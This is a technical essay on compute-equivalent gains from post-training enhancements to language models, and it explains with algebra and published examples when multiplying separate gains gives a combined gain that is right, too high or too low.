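# Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of AI enhancements: when the product is right, too high or too low

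## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses an improvement to an AI model as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a developer connects a finished language model to a calculator, and its score on a mathematics test rises as much as it would have with five times the training compute, the calculator has a gain of 5 on that test. These figures put very different techniques on one scale, and they help people who write safety rules guess how much a model could still improve after its release. Most published figures cover one technique at a time, but real systems combine several. An analyst can multiply the separate gains to estimate the combined gain, but the estimate may be too high or too low, depending on the techniques.

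### Training compute and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers often estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took a little over 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

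A scaling curve shows how one family of models performs on a benchmark as training compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Scores often follow an S-shape, rising slowly near the floor, faster in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves of this shape to results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. To find what a given amount of pre-training makes attainable, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, after any further training by the models' developers. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted score was 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose less consistently with compute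 for models that had only been pre-trained, and a bigger model sometimes scored below a smaller one. This complicates the CEG, which is measured relative to the unenhanced model.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), in which Davidson, Denain and colleagues survey techniques that improve a model after its main training. They call these techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds.

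Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools such as a web browser or a search engine. Prompting enhancements change only the input text. For example, a user can put a few solved examples before the question or ask for a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits a task into parts, passes text between several copies of the model and stores intermediate results; most AI agents work this way. Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce many answers, then select one by majority vote or by using a verifier, a second model that rates them. Data enhancements supply better data for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for an already trained model. These categories overlap, since an agent scaffold often generates and compares candidate answers too.

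The table gives one example of each, with the estimates of Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | Gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running, as a multiple of the plain model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer (calculator, search engine and others) | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
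| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | above 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | Verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | above 67 on mathematics benchmarks, about 5 on other science benchmarks | about 10% | 1 |

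### The definition

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps.

1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model with the same training compute and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, at which an unenhanced model would reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The training should be compute-optimal throughout, meaning that no other balance of model size and data would have reached the same performance with less compute.

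On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the enhanced model is a point directly above the plain scaling curve, at C. A horizontal line drawn right from that point meets the curve at C′. The line's length, log C′ − log C, is the logarithm of the gain. A gain of 10 has the same length wherever the line starts, and a gain of 5 is about 0.7 times as long. Multiplying two gains is equivalent to adding the lengths of their lines.

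The size of the gain can depend on the height at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain could equally be defined as the compute an enhanced model saves when it only has to match the old performance. This definition measures the horizontal gap between the plain and enhanced curves at height p, while theirs measures it at p*. The two agree if the curves are parallel. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same picture for improvements to training itself. A better method shifts the line to the left, and if it also changes the slope, the size of the shift depends on where it is measured.

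*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f of compute, such that training by the new method with C/f(C) matches training by the old method with C. The usual single number is the value of f at one level of compute. Where a method's performance levels off, f may be undefined, because no amount of compute would let that method match the other.

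An enhancement's gain is therefore specific to a benchmark, a family of models and a scale. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain of thought had a gain of about 9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using Google's PaLM models. With a different family of models on eight other datasets, they found seven gains between 1.2 and 2. The eighth figure was meaningless because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. They attributed the drop partly to the tasks, few of which were mathematical, and partly to PaLM, whose largest model had been trained on too little data for its size. Extra parameters had improved PaLM less than they should have, which made chain of thought look equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

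### Lower bounds and fitted estimates

The third step is the hard one because it requires a model that usually does not exist. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on other researchers' published results. Where they could, they settled for a lower bound on the gain. If a small enhanced model outperforms a larger plain one, and performance keeps rising with compute, then a plain model would need more training compute than the larger one had to match the small one. The gain is therefore greater than the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's.

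Toolformer, for example, is a language model of between 6 and 7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Its base model, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which by the rule of thumb above added only about 10^19 FLOP, a negligible amount. On benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Dividing GPT-3's training compute by GPT-J's gives a gain above 20. On question answering, the largest model Toolformer beat was OPT-66B, which took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is above 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it could use a translation system, so the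 gain is about 1.

The same enhancement therefore has a gain of 1, more than 7 or more than 20, depending on the task. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so some of the difference in their scores may have nothing to do with tools.

The size of a bound also depends on which models developers have trained. PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing two of them can only give a bound of about 8, 9 or 67. An enhancement with a true gain of 50 on the smallest model would be recorded as "above 8".

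The alternative is to fit a curve to the plain models' scores and read C′ off it. If the curve is P = f(C), the gain is f⁻¹(p*)/C. Davidson and colleagues did this for a method of training verifiers that rewards them for judging each step of a solution correctly. The older method looked only at the final answer. With the older method, a model with about 200 times more compute scored 20 percentage points higher. The new method raised the score by 8 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

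Fitted estimates can fall between the fixed steps that bounds are limited to, and they can also show a loss. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) applies the method to training runs that repeat some of their data. It fits a scaling law to runs without repetition, L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^(−0.317), where L is the model's error in predicting text and C is compute. It then inverts the law to find how much compute a run without repetition would have needed to reach the same error. One model with 344 million parameters had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67, so repetition in effect wasted a third of its compute.

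The drawback is that the gain is sensitive to the fit, and a flat stretch of the curve is enough to make it huge. In that same law, a 1% change in the part of the error that training can still remove changes the gain by about 3%. Benchmark scores usually change much less smoothly with compute than prediction error does, and there are fewer points to fit. For the fine-tuning on scientific papers in the table, the bound on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is 67, while a straight-line fit gives 1,700. Davidson and colleagues doubted that the real curve was so simple.

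### What the enhancements cost

Enhancements attracted attention because they looked cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The increase in the cost of inference (running the finished model) ranged from nothing to about 100 times, and was somewhat higher for the verifier in the table. A far wider range of people can afford this than can afford to pre-train a leading model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training (GPUs are the chips that do the computation) and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the pre-training figure.

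These proportions have not lasted. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, noted that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every few months. This training teaches a model to work through problems at length, and at that rate its compute would match the largest total training budgets in perhaps a year. Inference compute has also grown. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and several scores kept rising well past those limits. Both p and p* can therefore depend on how long the tester lets the model run, so a gain means little unless the tester reports that too.

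### From one gain to several

The 2023 figures are out of date, since they describe GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries, but the method is still in use. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, applies it to OpenAI's o1 and its successors and arrives at a gain of roughly 10. The gap in the original survey also still matters.

That gap concerns combinations of enhancements. The highest gains that Davidson and colleagues found all came from systems with more than one enhancement, though they had reasons to distrust each of those figures. An enhancement's isolated gain is its gain when added alone to a plain model. The combined gain is the gain from adding several enhancements to that same model. Multiplying the isolated gains gives a product estimate of the combined gain. On GSM8K, for instance, the survey gives a gain of about 9 for chain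 of thought and more than 26 for a verifier, and their product is 234. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the product is right, that model with both enhancements should do as well on these problems as a plain model trained with nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the usual estimate for GPT-4. However, the two gains were measured from different starting points, the 9 on PaLM and the 26 on versions of GPT-3 that had already been fine-tuned on the problems.

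Davidson and colleagues say one "might naively expect" the combined gain to be the product of the individual gains. They suspected that the true figure is much lower than this when the enhancements serve the same task, because multiplying a handful of ordinary gains produces an enormous one. They said they did not have enough data to test this, because few studies had reported results for the same enhancements both singly and together.

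## When multiplying gains gives the right answer

A few lines of algebra give the conditions under which the product of two gains is exactly right, and show whether the product is too high or too low when a condition fails.

### Two shifts of one curve

Let P0(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C. Suppose the score keeps rising with C, so that each score belongs to only one amount of compute. Enhancement A has a gain of gA if a model with A scores as well as a plain model with gA times the compute:

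PA(C) = P0(gA × C)

If gA is the same number at every C, the curve for models with A is the plain curve moved left along the logarithmic axis by log gA. Enhancement B has a gain of gB in the same sense:

PB(C) = P0(gB × C)

Neither equation covers a model that has both A and B. To cover one, an analyst also has to assume that B shifts the curve for models with A by the same factor as it shifts the plain curve.

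PAB(C) = PA(gB × C)

The rest is substitution. A model with A and compute gB × C scores as well as a plain model with gA times that much, so

PAB(C) = P0(gA × gB × C)

and the combined gain, G, is gA × gB. For example, let A have a gain of 3 and B a gain of 10, and let the developer train with 10^24 FLOP. Adding B to the model with A makes it as good as a model with A and 10^25 FLOP. That larger model is as good as a plain one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the combined gain is 30.

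The argument requires a plain curve that keeps rising, the same gain from A at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^24, and the same gain from B whether or not the model has A. Either of the last two conditions can fail while the other holds.

A gain of 10 means that the enhanced model matches one with ten times the compute on the benchmark in question, and it is easy to grant the assumption about B without noticing that the two models may differ in other ways. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra training compute tends to improve a model across domains, while many enhancements help in only one. A small model with a calculator might match a large model's arithmetic score and still be worse at laying out its reasoning. Chain of thought could then help the small model less than the large one, although they started from the same score.

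### Multiplying gains is adding logarithms

The product is right when the two enhancements' shifts in log compute add, because G = gA × gB means the same as log G = log gA + log gB.

The same thing happens if each enhancement adds a fixed amount to a model's capability, and capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and, in one of its analyses, fits this equation:

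capability = k × log F + b × (Y − Y0)

F is training compute, Y is the model's release date and Y0 is the date of the earliest model in the data. Each year adds b to capability, whatever the model's size, so a model released a year earlier needs exp(b/k) times the compute to match a newer one. The fitted value of b is 0.37, which makes this factor about 20 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 40. If two enhancements each added 0.37 in the same way, each would have a gain of 20. Together they would add 0.74 and have a gain of 20 × 20 = 400.

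The equation assumes that the additions are the same at every scale, so its fit is not evidence that real enhancements behave this way. Even the yearly figure is uncertain, because algorithms improved while compute was growing and the regression cannot cleanly separate their effects.

### The interaction ratio

The interaction ratio measures how far a combination departs from the product:

R = G / (gA × gB)

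Multiplying the isolated gains gives the right answer when R, the combined gain divided by the product of the isolated gains, is 1. The product is too high if R is below 1, because the gains overlap, and too low if R is above 1, because they compound. For example, if A has an isolated gain of 4, B has an isolated gain of 5 and the two together have a gain of 12, R is 12/20, or 0.6.

The ratio is symmetrical. In this example, B's gain is 5 on the plain model but only 12/4 = 3 on a model that already has A, and A's gain falls from 4 to 12/5 = 2.4 once B is in place. Both gains fall by the same factor of 0.6, so neither enhancement can be singled out as the one reducing the other's gain. With three or more enhancements, the product can be wrong for the full set even if it is right for every pair. For example, three enhancements could each have a gain of 2, and every pair a gain of 4, while all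 three together have a gain of only 5 instead of 8.

When people call two enhancements independent, they often mean that the ratio is 1, so B moves the curve equally far with and without A. In probability, two events are independent if the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Two enhancements could prevent errors that are independent in this probabilistic sense and still have a ratio far from 1, depending on the shape of the scaling curve. The gains of two techniques also may not multiply even if the techniques work in different ways. Gundlach and colleagues, who describe multiplication as the conventional assumption about improvements to training, give the example of the optimizer Adam. It makes transformers, the architecture behind current language models, more efficient to train, but the best models of the older LSTM type mostly used other optimizers. Adam's gain depends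 on the architecture, although an optimizer and an architecture are very different things.

### Isolated and conditional gains

B's conditional gain, given A, is the combined gain divided by A's isolated gain. With that definition,

combined gain = A's isolated gain × B's conditional gain

is always true, and no experiment could contradict it. The product estimate says something about the world only because it puts B's isolated gain in the place of the conditional one.

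Published gains are seldom labelled, so an analyst has to work out whether each one already includes the gain from another enhancement. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos had to do this for two coding techniques. CodeT has the model write tests for its own programs and uses them to choose the best program. Parsel splits a task into small functions and searches over combinations of different versions of them, and its results already included CodeT. They estimated gains of about 4 for CodeT and about 7 for Parsel on a coding benchmark, then reduced these to 2 and 4 for an average task. Multiplying 2 by 4 would have counted CodeT twice, so they divided 4 by 2 and credited Parsel with a further factor of 2.

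The evidence is less clear for LATS, the agent that searches a tree of possible actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Lifland and colleagues put the gain from LATS at about 400 by itself and about 1,800 with ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. They put ReAct alone at about 4. If the 400 is an isolated gain, the product estimate is 1,600 and the interaction ratio is about 1.1, which is good evidence that the two gains multiply. However, Davidson and colleagues also estimated 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, by comparing LATS with ReAct. If this is the same figure, 400 is the gain from LATS over ReAct, and 4 × 400 would be close to the combined gain whether or not the isolated gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues also had only two models from which to estimate the scaling curve, and called their figure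 very uncertain.

Sometimes only the conditional gain is available. The developers who made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on cleaned scientific papers also tested Minerva with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues fitted the gains, and dividing the combined gain by the gain from fine-tuning alone gives the conditional gain of voting after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Conditional gain of voting |
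|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The largest of these numbers is hard to believe because it depends on a straight-line fit. Even if the fits were perfect, the table would not give an interaction ratio, because it has no figure for PaLM with voting but without the fine-tuning.

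Ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time from a complete system, also measure conditional gains. In a system with just A and B, removing B leaves A, so the experiment measures B's gain as G/gA. Likewise, it measures A's gain as G/gB. The product of these two figures is G²/(gA × gB), which equals R × G. If this product is larger than the combined gain G, then R is above 1, and multiplying the isolated gains would have given too low a figure.

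Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they changed four components of a modern transformer back to older versions. Multiplying the gains from their ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33, or 2.7 when they used individual training curves instead of fitted ones. They conclude that the gains are less than multiplicative. They suggest that an older component might perform worse in a modern transformer than in an older one, as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Parts that work best together have compounding gains in the sense used here. With four components, the algebra no longer shows whether the gains compound, and someone would have to test this by adding each modern component on its own to the older transformer.

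### How InstructGPT reached 3,900

The largest gain in the summary table of Davidson and colleagues is "above 3,900", for InstructGPT. It comes from multiplying two conditional gains.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then had people rank the models' outputs and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned models further to produce outputs that got high scores from the reward model, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the main comparison, people judged each model's outputs against those of the 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned.

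GPT-3 improved clearly at each step, first with a carefully written prompt that included examples, then with fine-tuning, then with RLHF. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning improved on prompting by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and that RLHF improved on fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase would have. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of sizes is also the ratio of training compute. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900.

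This calculation doesn't test whether the gains are independent. The 130-fold gain is what RLHF adds to a model that has already been fine-tuned. A test would also need the gain from RLHF alone, but the comparison didn't include a version of GPT-3 that had RLHF without fine-tuning first. The 30-fold gain is conditional too, because the baseline already had a good prompt. Prompting was itself worth more than a 130-fold increase in size, so multiplying all the gains from plain GPT-3 onward would give about 500,000.

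Another reason Davidson and colleagues consider the 3,900 too optimistic is that RLHF trains the model to produce what people prefer, and the test also measured what people prefer. They found no gain on many other language benchmarks. The multiplication has a further weakness related to the sizes of the models.

### Gains that change with scale

So far A's gain has been the same at every level of compute. If it varies, write it as gA(C). Let h be the factor by which B shifts the curve for models with A, so that a model with both at compute C matches a model with A alone at h × C. That second model matches a plain model with gA(h × C) times its own compute. The combined gain is therefore

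G = h × gA(h × C)

with A's gain taken at the larger scale.

Suppose h is 10, and A's gain is 3 at C but 6 at 10C. The model with both enhancements at C matches a model with only A at 10C, which matches a plain model at 60C, so the true gain is 60. An analyst who measured each enhancement separately on the plain model at C, and found a gain of 10 for B, would multiply 3 by 10 and get 30. This product is too low because B makes the model perform like one with more compute, and A's gain is larger at higher compute.

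If A's gain instead shrinks as compute grows, the product is too high. If A's gain is 3 at C but only 1.5 at 10C, the combined gain is 15, but the product is still 30. A could even do harm at the larger scale. If its gain there is 0.8, the combined gain is 8, which is less than B's gain of 10 alone.

The error grows with B's gain, h. If A's gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the interaction ratio is 2 when h is 10, 4 when h is 100 and 8 when h is 1,000. When h is only 2, the ratio is about 1.2, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates.

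Varying gains also make "conditional gain" ambiguous. In the first example, a researcher who compares only models that have A will measure a gain of 10 for B, but dividing the combined gain by A's gain at C gives 60/3 = 20. The product is correct by definition only if it uses the 20, but a study that adds enhancements one at a time will usually report the 10.

The InstructGPT chain has this problem. The model sizes suggest that the 130 came from comparing 1.3 with 175 billion parameters, and the 30 from comparing 6 with 175 billion. So the small model with RLHF matches a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. For the combined gain to be 3,900, that fine-tuned model would have to match a prompted GPT-3 thirty times its size, with more than 5 trillion parameters. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the evidence for the 30 comes from a model of 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found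 that people preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a good prompt. That supports a combined gain of more than about 130. The other factor of 30 depends on fine-tuning giving the 175-billion-parameter model the same gain as the 6-billion-parameter one.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which generates many candidate programs for each problem and submits ten. Davidson and colleagues found a gain above 6 for a set of six techniques that improved its fine-tuning and its choice of programs, because a 300-million-parameter model with all six outperformed a 1-billion-parameter model with none. With the six techniques, the smaller model also outperformed a 9-billion-parameter one when it could generate a million candidates and the larger model only a thousand,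 which gives a further gain above 100. Multiplying the two figures to get a combined gain above 600 is justified only if the six techniques still give a gain of 6 at 9 billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from post-training enhancements rise with scale. Davidson and colleagues note that chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three agent scaffolds on five models, using two levels of a benchmark for general assistants. At the harder level, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Opus by as much as 28 percentage points, and the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to the study's prediction. The study measured these differences in score and did not convert them into compute.

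*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis for future work, that scaffolds might now matter less because of how models are trained. Developers increasingly train models inside a coding-agent loop, where they reward planning, running code and fixing errors over many turns. This may teach the model to do what a scaffold would otherwise do for it. If so, a scaffold's gain depends more on how much of this training a model has had than on the model's scale. The formula above would then give the wrong correction, because it only accounts for how the gain changes with compute.

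Nobody has yet measured how gains from post-training change with compute as carefully as Gundlach and colleagues did for some changes to pre-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that no clean function from compute to gain exists for these techniques, but suggests that many of them depend strongly on scale. This applies especially to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because a model has to solve such problems some of the time before there is any success to reward. The essay also cites a case where the gain shrinks with scale. Filtering the training data helps at small scales, but with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

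### Compute matched and compute saved

When gains vary with scale, it also matters whether they are defined by the compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one or by the compute the enhancement saves. Both definitions compare the same pairs of models, but the first states the gain at the enhanced model's compute and the second at the plain model's. In the example where A's gain rises, a model with A at C matches a plain model at 3C, and a model with A at 10C matches a plain model at 60C. The gain is therefore 3 at C and 6 at 10C under the first definition, and 3 at 3C and 6 at 60C under the second. The saving at C must be less than 3, and it is about 2.3 if the gain under the first definition doubles smoothly with every tenfold increase in compute.

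The combined gain is the same if the analyst measures each gain at the right point. Starting from a plain model at 60C, A reduces the compute needed to 10C, a factor of 6. B then reduces it to C, a factor of 10, so the product is again 60. But an analyst who multiplies A's gain at C by 10 gets 23, which is further from 60 than the first estimate of 30.

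## How the benchmark and its scaling curve change the result

Researchers measure test scores, then use a scaling curve to convert them into compute-equivalent gains. This conversion is least reliable for combinations of enhancements, because a model with several enhancements often scores higher than any unenhanced model in its family. The analyst then has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the choice of curve can determine whether the gains seem to overlap or compound.

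### The same scores on six curves

Suppose a plain model scores 40% on a benchmark, and adding either A or B alone raises the score to 60%. Suppose also that a plain model needs 100 times the compute to score 60%. Each enhancement then has an isolated gain of 100, whatever the shape of the curve, and the product estimate is 10,000.

The score this product implies does depend on the curve's shape. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each factor of 100 adds 20 points, so a plain model with 10,000 times the compute scores 80%. On a logistic curve, a common S-shape, each factor of 100 instead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by the same amount. Going from 40% to 60% raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying by 2.25 again gives odds of about 3.4, or a score of 77%.

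Now suppose each enhancement independently removes a third of the failures. The plain model fails on 60% of the questions, a model with A fails on 40%, and a model with both fails on 26.7%. The combined score is therefore 73.3%, below both predictions. On the straight line, this 33.3-point gain over the plain model is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^3.33, or about 2,150. On the logistic curve, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3,100. The interaction ratios are 0.22 and 0.31, so the gains seem to overlap heavily even though the enhancements are probabilistically independent.

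The table adds four more curves. All six pass through 40% at the plain model's compute and 60% at 100 times as much.

| Plain scaling curve | Score implied by the product | Gain implied by a score of 73.3% | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, rising from a 25% guessing rate | 82% | 1,450 | 0.15 |
| Straight line | 80% | 2,150 | 0.22 |
| Logistic | 77% | 3,100 | 0.31 |
| Power law in log accuracy | 75% | 5,100 | 0.51 |
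| Power law in failure rate | 73.3% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 80% | 72% | 23,000 | 2.3 |

When the enhancements' effects are independent in probability, the ratio is 1 only if the plain model's failure rate falls by the same fraction with every 100-fold increase in compute. If the benchmark has a ceiling, for example because a fifth of its answer keys are wrong, the same scores can show compounding. The gain is also very sensitive to the score near a ceiling, and on the last curve one more point would double it.

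The power law in log accuracy comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy, Q, followed −log Q = A/C^α on twelve benchmarks, with constants A and α for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored zero. For benchmarks with mislabelled questions, they proposed a version of the law with a maximum accuracy below 100%.

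It is hard to tell from data which curve is right. When Krajewski and colleagues used their curve to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those they had fitted, it missed by 2 points on average and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. A more flexible curve did slightly worse on average. The curves in the table differ by about ten points, but only at 100 times the compute of the larger plain model. The same difficulty arises in studies of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that S-shaped curves gave more stable fits than power laws, while in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted the observed scores well.

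Sometimes we can tell from the benchmark scores alone whether the product is too high or too low. If A and B together add more points than the sum of what each adds separately, the product is too low when the score rises in a straight line with log compute. It is also too low on any curve that only flattens as compute grows.

### Minerva

Minerva, the fine-tuned version of PaLM, is the clearest published case of a scaling curve producing very large gains. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports its scores at all three of PaLM's sizes. For majority voting, the 8-billion-parameter model generated 256 answers per question on MATH and fewer on other benchmarks.

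Davidson and colleagues estimated this model's gains from straight-line fits. Their estimates imply that voting after fine-tuning gave a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.2 on GSM8K but about 700 on MATH. The original scores show why the gain from voting varies so much. The last two columns below come from refitting plain PaLM's three scores with a straight line and with a logistic curve.

| Benchmark | Plain PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters | Points per tenfold compute | Points added by voting | Voting step, straight line | Voting step, logistic |
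|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5%, 4.4%, 8.8% | 4 | 11.3 | about 700 | about 5 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5%, 5.9%, 7.1% | 3 | 4.8 | about 36 | about 4 |
| GSM8K | 4.1%, 33.0%, 56.5% | 29 | 12.2 | about 2.7 | about 2.4 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0%, 39.1%, 58.7% | 20 | 7.8 | about 2.4 | about 2.3 |

Voting added slightly more points on GSM8K than on MATH, but its compute-equivalent gain is hundreds of times larger on MATH. Nearly all of that difference comes from how slowly plain PaLM improved on MATH, by only 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

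Davidson and colleagues called some of their figures "implausibly high", and the scores on MATH show why. The largest plain PaLM scored 8.8%, while the small Minerva with voting scored 25.4%. Converting that score into compute means extending the line to about 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM. All three plain scores are also near zero, where an S-shaped curve has hardly begun to rise. The logistic fit puts the gain from fine-tuning at just under 200 and the combined gain at about 1,000, instead of 1,200,000. That fit also uses only three points, so the lower figure isn't reliable either. The combined gain is therefore weak evidence about Minerva, since it changes about a thousandfold with the choice of curve.

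The refit also gives a lower gain for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, about 2.4 instead of the 5 that Davidson and colleagues published. This is why the voting step rises from 1.2 to 2.7. At 62 billion parameters the same line gives between 5 and 6, so the published 5 may belong to the larger model. On MMLU-STEM, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested voting with a chain-of-thought prompt but otherwise used a standard prompt, so the 2.4 for that step includes the effects of both voting and chain-of-thought prompting. The smallest PaLM scored 22% on this benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

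At 540 billion parameters there is a complete set of scores for GSM8K, because Lewkowycz and colleagues quote an earlier result for plain PaLM with voting. Plain PaLM scored 56.5%. Voting alone raised this to 74.4%, fine-tuning alone to 58.8%, and both together to 78.5%. The separate gains were 17.9 and 2.3 points, a total of 20.2, and the combined gain was 22. The gains therefore compound if the scaling curve is a straight line, with a ratio of about 1.15, and also if it flattens. I think this is weak evidence, because the excess is only 1.8 points and the largest Minerva had much less fine-tuning than the smaller ones.

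### Flat curves, falling curves and impossible tasks

If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the base-10 logarithm of an enhancement's gain is the number of points it adds divided by the number that a tenfold increase in compute adds. As the plain model's curve flattens, the gain therefore grows without limit, even if the enhancement adds no more points than before. The curve is nearly flat on OCWCourses, where plain PaLM improved by only 1.2 points between 62 and 540 billion parameters. A line through those two scores alone would put the gain from the voting step at more than 5,000 instead of 36.

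If the scaling curve falls, the calculation can turn an improvement into a loss, which is how chain of thought got its one meaningless estimate. The estimate uses scores on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28% to 43%. But Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the plain models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the line fell, so higher scores corresponded to less compute. They got a gain of 0.05, as if chain of thought had wasted 95% of the training compute. Lifland and colleagues point out that falling curves could also lead to infinite gains, because no increase in compute would match the enhanced model.

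A figure can look reasonable and still have this problem. The highest of the other seven estimates from these models is 2, for HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. But Lanham and colleagues found that chain of thought lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 71% to 66% at 175 billion parameters. The effect of chain of thought may reverse between the two sizes, or the plain line may slope downwards, in which case a drop in score would appear as a gain above 1.

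On some tasks, a plain model has no usable scaling curve. A language model without a scaffold cannot run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute lets it match an agent on tasks that require either. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues left out gains for many scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. This comparison gives a usable number, but an analyst cannot multiply it by gains measured from a plain model, because its baseline is an agent. Leaving such scaffolds out of the product is no better, because it omits enhancements that make new tasks possible.

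### Chain of thought on two model families

The estimates for chain of thought show how much the baseline matters. With PaLM, Davidson and colleagues found gains of about 9 on GSM8K, on another set of arithmetic problems and on questions about sports. The gain was above 67 on a task of joining the last letters of words, and smaller on several other benchmarks. With the later models that Lanham and colleagues tested, no usable estimate was above 2.

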